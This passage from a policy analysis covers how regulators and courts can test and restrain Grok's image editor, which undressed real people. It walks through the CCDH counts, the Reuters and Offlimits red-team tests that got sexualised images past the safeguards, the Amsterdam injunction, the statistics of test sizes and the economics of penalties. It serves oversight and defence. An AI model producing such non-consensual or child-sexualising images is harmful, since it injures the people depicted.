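For an enforcer, a comparison over time may be more useful than any of these shares. Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk promoted the editor with a picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days from then on, it posted more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many. The number fell sharply once X restricted image generation to paying users, but this does not show that the filters had improved, because charging for a feature also reduces harmless requests.

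CCDH also checked whether the images stayed online. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that 29 of the 101 images of children were still up on 15 January. Engadget adds that some images remained available at their own web addresses after X removed the posts. These findings bear on X's duty to take illegal material down quickly, which X could breach even if Grok stopped generating images.

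Outsiders can do this work only while they can get the data. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the campaign group AlgorithmWatch from researching such images. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier study that used data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January. A regulator with legal powers can demand the company's own records of requests, refusals and outputs. Those records would replace the estimate with a count, include the private surfaces and show what users had asked for.

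### Four tests after the fixes

Counting public posts became less informative once X restricted the @grok account, because much of the remaining abuse could happen in private. Journalists, Offlimits and Ofcom turned to tests instead.

Two days after X announced its January restrictions, The Guardian reported that it had still been able to make videos that undressed real women and post them on X, where anyone with an account could see them within seconds. The passage of the report that the Amsterdam District Court quoted doesn't give the number of attempts or refusals, so it shows that the safeguards could fail but not how often they did.

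Reuters ran a larger test, in which nine reporters sent Grok a series of requests after the January restrictions, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. They told Grok that the people in the photographs had not consented, and in some cases that they were abuse victims. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts at first, and 29 of 43 in a follow-up. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

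Those are failure rates of 82% and 67%. With so few requests, the apparent improvement could easily be due to chance. Neither figure is the failure rate for users in general, because reporters chose the requests to probe the safeguards. A court would probably find the comparison with other companies most useful, because the AI Act's test is whether safeguards match the state of the art. Three competitors refused what Grok accepted, which is good evidence that better safeguards were available.

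Reuters also found that the public @grok account no longer produced the same flood of images, while the chatbot still complied, according to *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the Irish Examiner's copy of the agency's story. Particle.news cites the Indian outlet MediaNama, which saw the @grok account still undressing women and found that X applied the limits inconsistently across paid accounts. Both could be right if the accounts or dates differed. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) summarized the Reuters test on 4 February, so the similar finding that The News International repeated in October probably comes from the same test and is not evidence about Grok in the autumn.

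Offlimits ran its test on 9 March, after meeting the companies' lawyers. It used a photograph of a real person to generate a video that showed the person in a sexualised context, with the face visible. It also generated images of a fictional girl who it said was about 14. One of these images was clearly sexualised but had no explicit nudity. Offlimits submitted screenshots to the court and gave no failure rate.

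Ofcom's researchers carried out its audit in February and March from accounts that Ofcom managed, and it should have been the most authoritative of the four. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023, since updated) links the audit to the investigation but does not give the number of accounts or requests. In October, Ofcom did not say whether the audit had uncovered the fault in X's age checks, and it published no results on whether Grok still undressed people. A regulator has reasons to withhold evidence during a case, but for now all the public evidence on X's fixes comes from journalists and a foundation.

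Later Ofcom research is better designed in one respect, because the notice allows researchers doing other compliance checks from summer 2026 to use accounts "not attributable to Ofcom". A company that can recognise the regulator's accounts could give them stricter safeguards than everyone else gets. Nothing public suggests that X did so, but an enforcer should not have to assume that it didn't.

### How the Amsterdam judge weighed one video

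In response to Offlimits' evidence, the companies' lawyers wrote in a letter that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material, although Offlimits had one video showing otherwise. The judgment gives two dates for the letter, 6 March and 9 March.

The judge began with the companies' own statements. The companies had told the court that their safeguards made it impossible for Grok to respond to requests for child abuse material, but in the same proceedings they argued that a 100% guarantee of compliance was technically impossible. A charitable reading is that the filters are meant to refuse every such request, though no filter is perfect. On that reading, the first claim describes what the companies intended the filters to do, while the court needed to know what they actually did.

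The judge relied heavily on the video. Nobody disputed that Grok had made it without checking for consent, or that this involved the person's data. The judge provisionally held that it breached the person's data protection and privacy rights, and found it plausible that Grok still helped users make such images. The companies replied that they had repeated Offlimits' prompts and that Grok-in-X refused them. The judge found this insufficient to remove the doubt. Refusals in Grok-in-X on a later day do not show what the app or website would do, or what happened on 9 March.

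The legal status of the pictures of the girl was harder to decide because she was fictional and her age was uncertain. The judge left that question open and treated the pictures as another reason to doubt Grok's safeguards. The judge also doubted X's safeguards, because the X companies had not claimed that their checks on sharing images were stricter than Grok's checks on generating them.

This reasoning suits interim proceedings, where a claim has to be plausible and the court can act on reasonable doubt about the company's assurances. It would be weaker in a full trial. One video disproves a claim of impossibility, but it would be consistent with a claim that Grok refuses 99.9% of such requests. Had the companies made that claim and backed it with test results, the judge would have had to decide how many failures the law tolerates, which is a much harder question. The judge also applied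 the companies' claim to the penalties, remarking that if the images really were impossible to make, the companies would never have to pay.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose an enforcer sends Grok 300 prohibited requests and Grok refuses them all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. A feature that fails on 1% of prohibited requests would therefore pass the test about 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the enforcer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. For any test with no failures, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number of requests.

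| Requests, all refused | Highest plausible failure rate | Bad outputs per million such requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

If a platform receives a million prohibited requests a day, a clean test of 300 is therefore compatible with up to 10,000 bad outputs a day. The million is illustrative but not unrealistic. CCDH's estimate works out at about 270,000 sexualised images a day, and if Grok received that many prohibited requests, a 1% failure rate would let through 2,700.

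The arithmetic assumes that the requests are independent and resemble what users send. Three hundred versions of one sentence are closer to a single test than to 300. Users can also retry, and someone who makes 100 independent attempts against a 1% failure rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An enforcer therefore has to consider persistent users as well as average ones.

Before testing begins, the enforcer should set a pass mark that specifies a failure rate, a level of confidence and the kind of request it covers. "No failures in our tests" is a poor standard, because a company can meet it by testing very little. Setting a pass mark need not mean permitting some abusive images. The enforcer can use it to decide whether the safeguards as a whole are adequate and still require the company to correct every failure that comes to light. This is much like how the AI Act's ban works.

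The definition of a failure needs as much care as the number. After the January restrictions, Conger and colleagues found that @grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still dressed them in other close-fitting clothes. Grok would have done well on a test that checked only for bikinis. A test made up only of prohibited requests has the opposite flaw, because an image editor can pass it by refusing everything, including edits to a holiday photograph or a medical illustration. The test should therefore include lawful requests and set a limit on wrongful refusals.

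Each surface needs its own test. If an enforcer splits 300 requests among the five surfaces in the Amsterdam case, each gets 60, and finding no failures on a surface rules out only failure rates above about 5% there. Results may also differ between free and paid accounts, and between still images and video. Testing every combination could take 20 separate tests of 300 requests, or 6,000 in all. That is too many for a few reporters typing by hand, but manageable for an authority that can order the company to provide automated access. The automated requests must pass through the same filters as ordinary users' requests, or the results may not apply to those users.

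Results also go out of date. A new model may comply with requests that the old one refused, and so may the same model after a change to a filter or default setting. Reuters tested Grok in early 2026, so its results don't show whether Grok is safe in December. An enforcer should require a new test before each significant update and occasional unannounced tests between updates. Each test should repeat some earlier requests, so that results can be compared, and include new ones, because a company can train its system to pass a test it has seen.

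### Testing for child abuse material

For adults, testers can use photographs of consenting volunteers, which avoids the new British offence of requesting an intimate image without consent. Volunteers can't solve the problem for children because, as Ofcom explains, British law forbids possessing intimate or sexual images of under-18s, including artificial ones. A test that produced such an image could leave the tester in possession of illegal material. Researchers who only collect public posts run a similar risk. CCDH took precautions to avoid accessing child abuse material, and Bouchaud documented the worst outputs but did not publish them.

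xAI and X told the Amsterdam court that they had not tested prompts with underage ages because the law prohibits it. The judge held this against them, which may seem harsh, since companies should not break the law to prove that they obey it. But the objection was to their certainty. A company that has not been able to test a safeguard directly can describe it and explain why it should work, but cannot claim to know that failure is impossible.

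Lawful methods can provide part of the answer. Testers can use harmless requests to check whether the system recognises children in ordinary photographs. Inspectors can examine the filters and the records of how those filters handled real users' attempts, while a specialist body such as the Internet Watch Foundation classifies any images. In November 2025 the British government also proposed letting authorised developers and child protection bodies test AI models for this material under controlled conditions.

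Tests on images of adults also help show the risk to children. If an image editor will undress adults, a child's safety depends on the software estimating her age correctly, which it will sometimes fail to do. Such errors do much less harm when the software blocks these edits for everyone.

### What testers should tell the company

After the meeting on 9 March, the companies complained that Offlimits had said its tests succeeded without giving details. They asked for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results, so they could investigate and add safeguards if necessary. This request is reasonable, because engineers struggle to repair a fault they cannot reproduce, and security researchers routinely give a company the details of a flaw before publishing them.

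The complaint was weaker in this case than it sounds, because the companies had left Offlimits' letter of 4 February unanswered for a month, and Offlimits sent examples two days after they asked. xAI could also test for failures itself.

If an enforcer hands over every successful prompt, however, the company can block those prompts, run them again and announce that the problem is gone. The enforcer can avoid this by preparing two sets of prompts of the same kind, giving the company one set with the full results and keeping the other secret for the retest. Engineers then have what they need to find the fault, and a company that has only blocked the disclosed prompts will still fail the retest.

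## Ordering the company to disable or change the feature

Once tests show that a feature still does harm, an enforcer needs legal authority to make the company fix or disable it. Several laws grant this authority, and they differ mainly in how early the enforcer can act and who writes the terms.

| Power | Who uses it | Before a finding of breach? | What it can require |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
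| DSA interim measures (Article 70) | European Commission | Yes | Temporary steps, such as suspending a function |
| DSA commitments (Article 71) | European Commission, if the company offers them | Yes | Whatever the company has promised |
| DSA non-compliance decision (Article 73) | European Commission | No | Steps that end the breach by a deadline |
| Limits on data processing (GDPR, Article 58(2)) | Data protection authorities | In urgent cases | Changing, restricting or stopping a use of personal data |
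| Confirmation decision (Online Safety Act) | Ofcom | No | Specified steps by a deadline |
| Civil injunction | Courts, when a victim or organisation sues | Yes, in interim proceedings | Doing or stopping a specified act |
| US consent order | FTC or a state attorney general, if the company agrees | Yes | Terms that the two sides negotiate |

Article 70 suited the first weeks of the Grok episode best. To use it, the Commission needs to show only that a breach looks likely on the evidence so far (a prima facie breach) and that there is an urgent risk of serious harm to users. The measure lasts for a set, renewable period. When it opened its case in late January, the Commission could therefore have suspended the image editor first and judged X's risk assessments later. By then X had announced its own restrictions, which probably made the urgency harder to show. Vergnolle also describes intense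 pressure from the US administration on European regulators to scale back DSA enforcement.

Commitments under Article 71 of the Digital Services Act can end a case without any finding of breach. They are quicker than a full decision, but the company writes the first draft of them. A decision under Article 73 comes at the end of an investigation and sets a deadline for complying. In December 2025, the Commission issued a decision partly about X's paid blue checkmarks and gave the company 60 working days to explain how it would fix them.

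An order under the GDPR can have the same effect as an order to disable a feature, although the regulation does not mention features. An image editor cannot alter a photograph of a real person without processing personal data, so a ban on that processing stops the editor from altering such photographs. The ban does not cover pictures of invented people, including invented children.

In Britain, Ofcom can require specific steps only in a confirmation decision, at the end of an investigation, so it cannot quickly order X to suspend a feature. Courts can make urgent interim orders under the Act, but only against other businesses, such as payment firms and internet providers. The British system can therefore restrict the whole service faster than it can suspend one feature, when the narrower remedy should be the faster one.

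American regulators often settle cases through consent orders, which can bind a company for 20 years. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed with the FTC to stop using facial recognition for surveillance in its shops for five years. X is already under an FTC order, and the 2022 version requires it to examine the privacy and security risks of new products. That requirement should cover an editor that works on everyone's photographs.

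Victims can also go to court without waiting for a regulator. The British MP Jess Asato is suing xAI in the High Court in London over images that users made after she criticised Musk and Grok. She wants an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). Civil cases can be slow, though. KQED reports that xAI asked a federal judge in California to pause a suit over Grok's images while related criminal proceedings continue.

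### Four earlier attempts

The Commission's quickest success came against TikTok. In April 2024 the company launched TikTok Lite, a smaller version of its app, in France and Spain. Its rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, which they could exchange for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission feared that the programme was addictive, especially for children, and suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risks before launch. On 22 April it opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the programme under Article 70. TikTok suspended it two days later. The company also promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to replace it with one that got around the withdrawal, and the Commission made that promise binding in August.

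The case took 105 days, and the rest of TikTok kept running. The Commission complained, much as it now does about Grok, that the platform had released a risky function without assessing it first. But TikTok had little to lose, since the programme was new and available in only two EU countries, while Grok is central to Musk's plans for X. The threat of an order may work less well on a company willing to fight for the feature.

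X's first dispute over Grok in Europe produced a much narrower result. In August 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission went to the Irish High Court because X was using Europeans' public posts to train the model. X gave an undertaking to stop using personal data it had collected from those posts between 7 May and 1 August. The regulator ended the case in September, when X made the undertaking permanent. Grok stayed available throughout. The undertaking covered only the use of that data for training, so it did not limit what Grok could later do with a photograph.

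The Snapchat case was more directly about a bundled feature. In April 2023 Snap gave all its users My AI, a chatbot at the top of their list of conversations, which at first only paying subscribers could remove. That October the Information Commissioner's Office provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks, especially to children aged 13 to 17, and warned that Snap might have to stop offering My AI in Britain. Snap kept My AI available throughout the investigation and rewrote its risk assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 without an order.

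That outcome was fair if the problem was a poor assessment. But a company could write an excellent assessment of Grok and still have an image editor that undresses people, so an order about Grok has to address what the feature does as well as the assessment.

A Dutch case against Meta shows that redesigning a feature is much harder than turning it off. The DSA entitles users to a feed that does not rely on profiling them. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued because Facebook and Instagram did not preserve users' choice of that feed. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court gave Meta's Irish company two weeks to make the choice persist when users closed the app or moved around in it, and to make the option easy to reach on several named pages.

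Meta appealed, and the appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year. The Dutch general election on 29 October, a major reason for the urgency, therefore took place without the changes. Meta said it made them on 6 January 2026 for all but about 4% of users, who kept the old design until mid-March while the company looked for bugs.

On 10 March, the appeal court accepted that two weeks had been unrealistic (Gerechtshof Amsterdam, 2026), but it upheld the order, refused Meta more time for the remaining 4%, and doubled the maximum penalty. Meta had by then dropped its main objections from the appeal, saying it would raise them in full proceedings.

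Bits of Freedom also complained that users who chose the new feed lost some essential functions. The court did not consider this complaint because the group had not based a claim on it. A company can therefore obey an order while making the lawful option unpleasant to use, unless the order expressly forbids that.

TikTok turned off its rewards in two days, while Meta needed three months to rebuild its settings. An enforcer should therefore set separate deadlines for suspending a feature and for fixing it, so that users have some protection while engineers work on the fix.

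### What the Amsterdam court ordered

The Offlimits judgment of 26 March 2026 is the most detailed order yet against Grok. *Dutch court orders xAI, Grok not to create, distribute non-consensual sex images* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star, calls it one of the first times a judge has considered xAI's responsibility for making such tools.

The judge first had to establish jurisdiction over two American companies and an Irish one. Under the GDPR, people can sue a data controller in the country where they live. The Amsterdam District Court found that xAI's European privacy policy named xAI as the controller of Dutch residents' data, while X's policy named XIUC. The judge did not cite *Russmedia*, which Jahangir connects to the ruling, and did not need to because the companies' own policies identified the controllers. For X Corp., which does not serve the Netherlands, the judge relied on a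 Dutch rule that allows closely connected claims to proceed together.

Offlimits did not have to name any victims or show how many people it represented, because Dutch law relaxes these requirements for a foundation that sues in the public interest and does not seek damages. This makes the Dutch route easier than Asato's for people who want the images to stop but do not want to be named in court.

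xAI and X argued that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. The judge did not decide whether the companies were liable alongside users, because an injunction did not depend on it. xAI controls what Grok can do, which made it the right party to prevent the images. The company has since pursued the users' side of the argument. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*, it sued a South Carolina man in July for allegedly using Grok to make child abuse material. Even if xAI wins, the Amsterdam reasoning still holds, since a court can punish the user and also require the company to repair its software.

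The bans on using AI to undress people in images rest on the GDPR. Invented children have no personal data, so for child abuse images the judge relied on the general duty of care in Dutch tort law. The different legal bases explain much of each ban's scope.

| Company | What it must not do | Reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | Generate or distribute sexual images with a function that undresses people without their explicit consent | People who live in the Netherlands |
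| xAI | Make, distribute, offer, display or possess child abuse images made with Grok | Acts in the Netherlands |
| XIUC | Offer Grok within X while Grok breaks either ban | The same as the two bans |
| X Corp. | Offer Grok within X while Grok breaks the ban on undressing | People who live in the Netherlands |

X Corp. has a narrower duty because the court's jurisdiction depends on where the harm occurs. If X shows a fake nude of a woman from Utrecht to people in Texas, she suffers the harm in the Netherlands, so a Dutch judge can act. The judge found no jurisdiction over showing those people a similar image of an invented child, because no one in the Netherlands suffers a comparable harm.

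The two bans on offering Grok within X are the most original part of the order. They take effect whenever xAI is in breach and end when the breach does, so Offlimits doesn't need to return to court for a second order. They cover all of Grok, including harmless chat, but leave X's posts and messages available. Because the bans on xAI are not limited to Grok's use inside X, an unlawful image made in the standalone app would require X to remove Grok from the platform. This gives the group a strong reason to fix Grok everywhere it is offered.

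It is hard to tell when a breach has ended. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the ban lasts while people can still exploit Grok to make illicit content, but the judgment uses the narrower condition that Grok "acts in breach". Suppose Grok generates a fake undressed image of a Dutch woman on Monday and nobody finds another case until Friday. On the Observatory's reading, the ban covers the whole week if the weakness remained. On the narrower reading, X could argue that it was free to offer Grok from Tuesday to Thursday. The order should have said that the ban continues until the company shows that it has repaired the fault.

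Each company must also confirm to Offlimits in writing that it has complied and explain how. The judge rejected xAI's argument that it had already explained enough. This part of the order sets no deadline for the written accounts, although Jahangir reports one of ten working days. It also refers to the wrong clauses. X Corp. must confirm that it has complied with xAI's penalty clause, and XIUC must confirm that it has complied with X Corp.'s duty to write a letter. Both flaws also appear in the authoritative Dutch text from Rechtbank Amsterdam (2026). A court would probably read both references as the judge intended, but a company that owes €100,000 a day could still argue over each mistake.

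It is unclear whether the companies appealed or have had to pay any penalties. An appeal would not by itself have suspended the order, because the judge made it enforceable immediately. The companies would have had to ask the appeal court for a suspension, as Meta did. It is also unclear what X changed in response to the order. The judgment describes only safeguards that predate it, so they are not evidence of its effect. The written accounts might contain this information, but the companies have to give them only to Offlimits, and the order does not require anyone to publish them.

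### Should an order ban a function or a result?

An order can require xAI to turn off a function, such as image editing, or to stop producing a result, such as fake nudes. Anyone can check within minutes whether the editing button is gone, and the company cannot argue about what counts as sexual. But removing the button also prevents harmless edits, such as brightening a holiday photograph, and the company might offer the same edits through a chat box. An order about the result allows harmless edits and covers new ways of making the banned images, but it is much harder to check because a filter can work on one request and fail on the next.

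The Amsterdam order combines the two, banning sexual images made with "functionality whereby persons are partially or wholly undressed" without their explicit consent. This complicates testing, because a volunteer who agrees to a test has consented, and xAI could argue that the resulting image does not break the ban. Offlimits could reply that Grok never checked for consent and would have undressed anyone. A better clause would forbid the edit unless the company had first verified consent, so that failing to check would itself be a breach.

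The emphasis on undressing may also be too narrow. Asato's claim cites a video that she says showed her being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault. A video like that could be sexual and deeply threatening even if the person in it stays fully clothed.

Enforcers should use both kinds of ban at different times. When the safeguards have just failed, the enforcer should suspend a clearly defined function, because nobody can yet trust the company's filters. Once the company passes an independent test, it can restore the function, and the ban should then cover only harmful results. That way, users lose harmless edits for weeks rather than permanently.

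An order should also cover every place where the company offers the feature, including any it adds later. Covering the Grok website and app need not make the order more severe, since it can forbid the same images everywhere without restricting the rest of each service.

The named companies may also change. KQED reports that Musk folded xAI into SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. The Amsterdam order names X.AI LLC and does not mention successors. A new name does not normally free a company from a judgment, but moving the model to another company in the group could start a dispute over whether the order still applies. Adding a sentence that binds any company taking over the feature would make such a dispute much harder to start.

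### Whose location should count?

A geoblock based on the user's location, like the one xAI promised in January, does little to protect a woman in Utrecht if a man in Leeds uses the feature to undress her in an image. The Amsterdam order protects her because of where she lives, wherever the user is. Invented children have no place of residence, so the judge had to rely on where the material depicting them was made or distributed.

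Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban on undressing people in photographs applies worldwide, because Grok doesn't check where those people live and xAI can therefore protect Dutch residents only by removing the function for everyone. The argument is persuasive about what compliance requires. Guessing where someone lives from a photograph would be unreliable, and checking would mean collecting more personal data.

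Legally, however, the order protects only Dutch residents. Offlimits had asked for a ban that protected them "in any event", which could have covered other people too, but the judge dropped those words. If Grok generates an undressed image of a Canadian in Toronto, xAI has not broken the order, even if the same weakness puts people in Utrecht at risk. Offlimits says the court granted all its claims, but the judge narrowed this one, limited X Corp.'s duties and capped the penalties.

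Orders that openly apply worldwide are more controversial. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), a case about insults to an Austrian politician, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law on online services did not prevent a national court from ordering content removed worldwide, provided the national court respected international law. The Court of Justice had ruled a few days earlier that EU law did not require Google to apply Europe's "right to be forgotten" to its search results in every country, but did not forbid national authorities from ordering this.

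An Australian judge was more cautious in 2024, when the country's online safety regulator wanted X to hide a video of a Sydney church stabbing from users worldwide. X had geoblocked the video in Australia. The Federal Court refused to extend a temporary order for worldwide removal, partly because a global ban would override the laws of countries where the video was lawful. The regulator later dropped the case.

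The worry is that if every country could impose its rules everywhere, people would be left with only the speech that the strictest government allowed. A ban based on where the victim lives is easier to defend because it protects people with a real connection to the court's country, and few governments would insist that their citizens be allowed to create fake nude images of them. The same method would be harder to defend if a government used it to stop foreigners from drawing its president.

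### Time limits and review

The Amsterdam order has no end date or scheduled review, so Offlimits doesn't have to prove its case again every few months. But Grok has changed since March, and a restriction based on one version may be unnecessary or ineffective for the next. DSA interim measures, by contrast, must apply for a fixed period. France's highest administrative court also objected to the lack of a fixed end when it ruled against the government's block on TikTok in New Caledonia.

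An order suspending a whole function should have an early end date, and the enforcer should have to justify any extension. A ban on illegal images can last longer because it restricts much less lawful speech, but the company should be able to ask for changes when it has new evidence.

### A model order

Imagine a messaging app called Tern, with encrypted chats and an AI image editor called Retouch that appears in every conversation and on a separate website. Tests have shown that Retouch undresses people. A court could order the following:

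1. Tern must take all reasonable steps to prevent Retouch from producing prohibited images of people who live in this country, wherever the user is. If Tern cannot tell where someone lives, it must treat that person as a resident.
2. Within 48 hours, Tern must also turn off Retouch's editing of photographs and videos of people for users in this country. This applies to every surface, including any that Tern adds later.
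3. Tern may restore those edits on a surface once an independent tester confirms that Retouch refused at least 3,000 varied requests for prohibited images there, without a failure, and wrongly refused no more than 5% of ordinary edits.
4. A prohibited image is a realistic image that shows an identifiable person naked, in underwear or swimwear that the original did not show, or in a sexual or sexually violent scene. An image is not prohibited if Tern first verified that this person was an adult and had agreed to it. Sexual images of children, real or invented, are always prohibited. For invented children, clause 1 applies to the use of Retouch in this country.
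5. Tern must correct any failure within 24 hours of learning of it. If it does not, clause 2 applies again until Tern passes a new test.
6. Tern must keep its messages, calls and groups running, and must not make them worse because of this order. Nothing here requires Tern to read encrypted messages.
7. Within ten working days, Tern must give the court a written account of its measures and publish a version without details that would help people evade them.
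8. Clause 2 ends after six months unless the court renews it. Either side may ask the court to change the order if there is new evidence.
9. The order binds any company that takes over Retouch.

The broad restriction in clause 2 affects only users in the court's own country. For users elsewhere, clause 1 blocks only the prohibited images. If Retouch passed the test in clause 3, its highest plausible failure rate would be about 0.1%.

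Clause 6 matters for a messaging app in a way it would not for public posts on X. When someone presses the Retouch button, the photograph leaves the encrypted chat and goes to Tern's servers, where a filter can examine it. Tern doesn't have to look at anything people send without using the editor. If Retouch ran entirely on people's phones, Tern would have to build the filter into the app or turn off the function in an update.

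### Are the terms too vague?

A company facing large daily penalties should be able to tell what it must not do. "Partially undressed" could mean wearing a bikini, baring a shoulder or taking off a jacket. The Amsterdam order narrows this by covering only sexual images, but people also disagree about which images are sexual. The order may cover some of the bikini pictures that the AI Act's ban leaves out, though the judge did not say so.

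Since the 1964 *Lexington* judgment, Dutch courts have read broadly worded bans as covering only acts that nobody could seriously doubt are forbidden. This makes the penalties fairer to companies, but it weakens the order in doubtful cases, such as the close-fitting clothes that @grok still allowed after the January restrictions. A company can design its filters to block clear violations but allow doubtful cases. A definition with concrete examples, like clause 4 of the model, leaves less room for this than a general phrase or a list of banned garments.

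A ban can also be clear but impossible to obey perfectly. The Amsterdam order makes no allowance for an occasional failure. Under Dutch law, if compliance proves impossible, a company can go back to court and ask for the penalties to be reduced or cancelled. The model order deals with the problem in advance by requiring reasonable steps, a measurable test and quick repairs.

### Lawful images

Any filter strict enough to stop most fake nudes will also refuse some lawful pictures, such as a woman's preview of herself in a swimsuit she may buy or a cartoonist's image of a government minister in bathing trunks. Asato's request raises this issue because an order against all "manipulated images" of a politician could cover satire as well as abuse. It could also require xAI to store a template of Asato's face so that Grok could recognise her in new photographs. An order limited to sexual images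 of anyone who has not agreed would protect both her and less famous people without either effect.

American courts are likely to examine such restrictions most closely because the US Constitution strongly protects speech. xAI is challenging Minnesota's ban on AI-generated fake nudes, the first such state law. Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026) reports that a federal judge left the ban in force in September while the constitutional case continues. The decision is encouraging for regulators, but it is not a ruling that the ban is constitutional.

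Lawful users also lose something under such an order, and how much depends heavily on what the order leaves available. A person who can't try on a virtual swimsuit in Retouch can use a shop's own try-on tool and can still talk to everyone on Tern, so they lose much less than they would if they lost the messaging app.

### Should judges design software?

Judges rarely know how an image model works, and a detailed technical order could require a poor fix or prevent a better one. In the Bits of Freedom appeal, the judges had to consider product design in such detail that they ruled on whether a small "v" on Instagram indicated a menu clearly enough. They decided that it did, because a downward arrow is commonly used for this purpose.

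European courts can avoid some of this by ordering a result and letting the company choose how to achieve it. In *UPC Telekabel* (2014), a case about an internet provider and a pirate film site, the EU's Court of Justice accepted an order that specified no technical measures, provided the company could escape penalties by showing it had taken all reasonable measures.

An order that sets only a general standard can be too vague to enforce. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a US appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to make its data security reasonable, because the order did not identify any specific act the company had to stop. A judge could have enforced it only by inventing the standard during the penalty hearing.

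An order that sets a test for the feature to pass avoids most of both problems. The court decides how often the editor may fail, which images count as failures and which lawful edits must still work. Engineers decide whether to retrain the model, filter the requests or check the finished pictures, and an independent tester measures the result. The judge still has to choose the pass mark, which is a decision about acceptable risk, but courts regularly make such decisions in cases about unsafe cars and medicines.

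## Making the company comply

Tern could ignore even a perfectly drafted order. A company usually complies when it expects to lose more by refusing than by complying and believes the authority can collect the penalty. Neither condition is certain to hold for X and xAI, which belong to a rich American group whose owner is quick to fight regulators.

### How large the penalties are

The Amsterdam court set a penalty of €100,000 a day for each company that breached its order, up to €10 million per company. A company that stayed in breach would reach that cap after 100 days. The order would still bind it, but it would owe no further penalties until Offlimits persuaded a judge to set a new one.

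Regulators' penalties mostly depend on turnover. SpaceX, which now owns both X and xAI, is a useful example because it published its accounts before a planned share sale. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) gives its 2025 revenue as $18.67 billion (about €16.4 billion at $1.14 to the euro). The AI unit, which contains X and xAI, brought in $3.2 billion of that (about €2.8 billion), according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026).

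| Sanction | Legal maximum | Counting all of SpaceX | Counting only the AI unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amsterdam penalty | €100,000 a day per company, capped at €10 million each | €30 million for three companies | The same |
| DSA fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | €981 million | €168 million |
| DSA periodic penalty | 5% of average daily turnover, per day | €2.24 million a day | €384,000 a day |
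| Online Safety Act fine | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | €1.64 billion | €280 million |
| GDPR fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | €654 million | €112 million |
| AI Act fine for a banned practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | €1.14 billion | €196 million |

The choice of column changes the result almost sixfold, so companies dispute it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta challenges Ofcom’s online safety fine maths in UK court*, reports that Meta wants British fines to be based on the regulated services in the countries where they operate, not on worldwide revenue. Ofcom replies that its rules set only the maximum fine. The High Court had not ruled by the end of October.

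### When paying is cheaper

If obeying an order cost the group €200,000 a day in lost subscriptions (an invented figure), obeying it for a year would cost €73 million.

Under the Amsterdam order, three companies in breach would together owe €300,000 a day, up to a cap of €30 million, which they would reach on day 100. If obeying costs them €200,000 a day in total, it is cheaper than paying the penalties at first, but its total cost passes €30 million on day 150. After that, companies that cared only about money would rather have paid. Over a full year, paying is cheaper whenever obeying costs more than about €82,000 a day.

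A DSA periodic penalty has no such cap. At the maximum rate, it would come to €818 million over the year if the Commission counted all of SpaceX, or €140 million if it counted only the AI unit. Both are well above €73 million, but a company also considers the chance that it will never have to pay. Defiance looks cheaper than compliance only if the company puts its chance of paying below about 9% for the larger sum, or below 52% for the smaller one. A company with good lawyers might well put its chance below 52%.

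Under the DSA, the Commission can charge periodic penalties only after a company disobeys a decision, such as an interim measure or a finding of breach. It has made neither in the Grok case, so X owes no daily penalty there, however long the investigation takes.

The hypothetical €200,000 figure is probably too high for xAI. A filter that blocks requests to undress people in images leaves subscribers with nearly everything they pay for, so xAI has little financial reason to defy an order like Amsterdam's. If it defied one anyway, it would more likely be to avoid a precedent or to defend Musk's view of free speech, and a larger fine may not deter it in either case.

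### The €120 million fine

The only DSA fine on X so far was for three breaches unrelated to Grok. The Commission imposed the €120 million fine on 5 December 2025, and *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) describes the breaches. X sold blue checkmarks that made accounts look verified, though it had not meaningfully checked who owned them. Its public ad archive left out key information, including who had paid for the ads. X also failed to give researchers effective access to public data.

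Musk attacked the decision, and X closed the Commission's advertising account, accusing the Commission of misusing a posting tool. In February, X asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. Musk and xAI's holding company also brought their own cases, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*.

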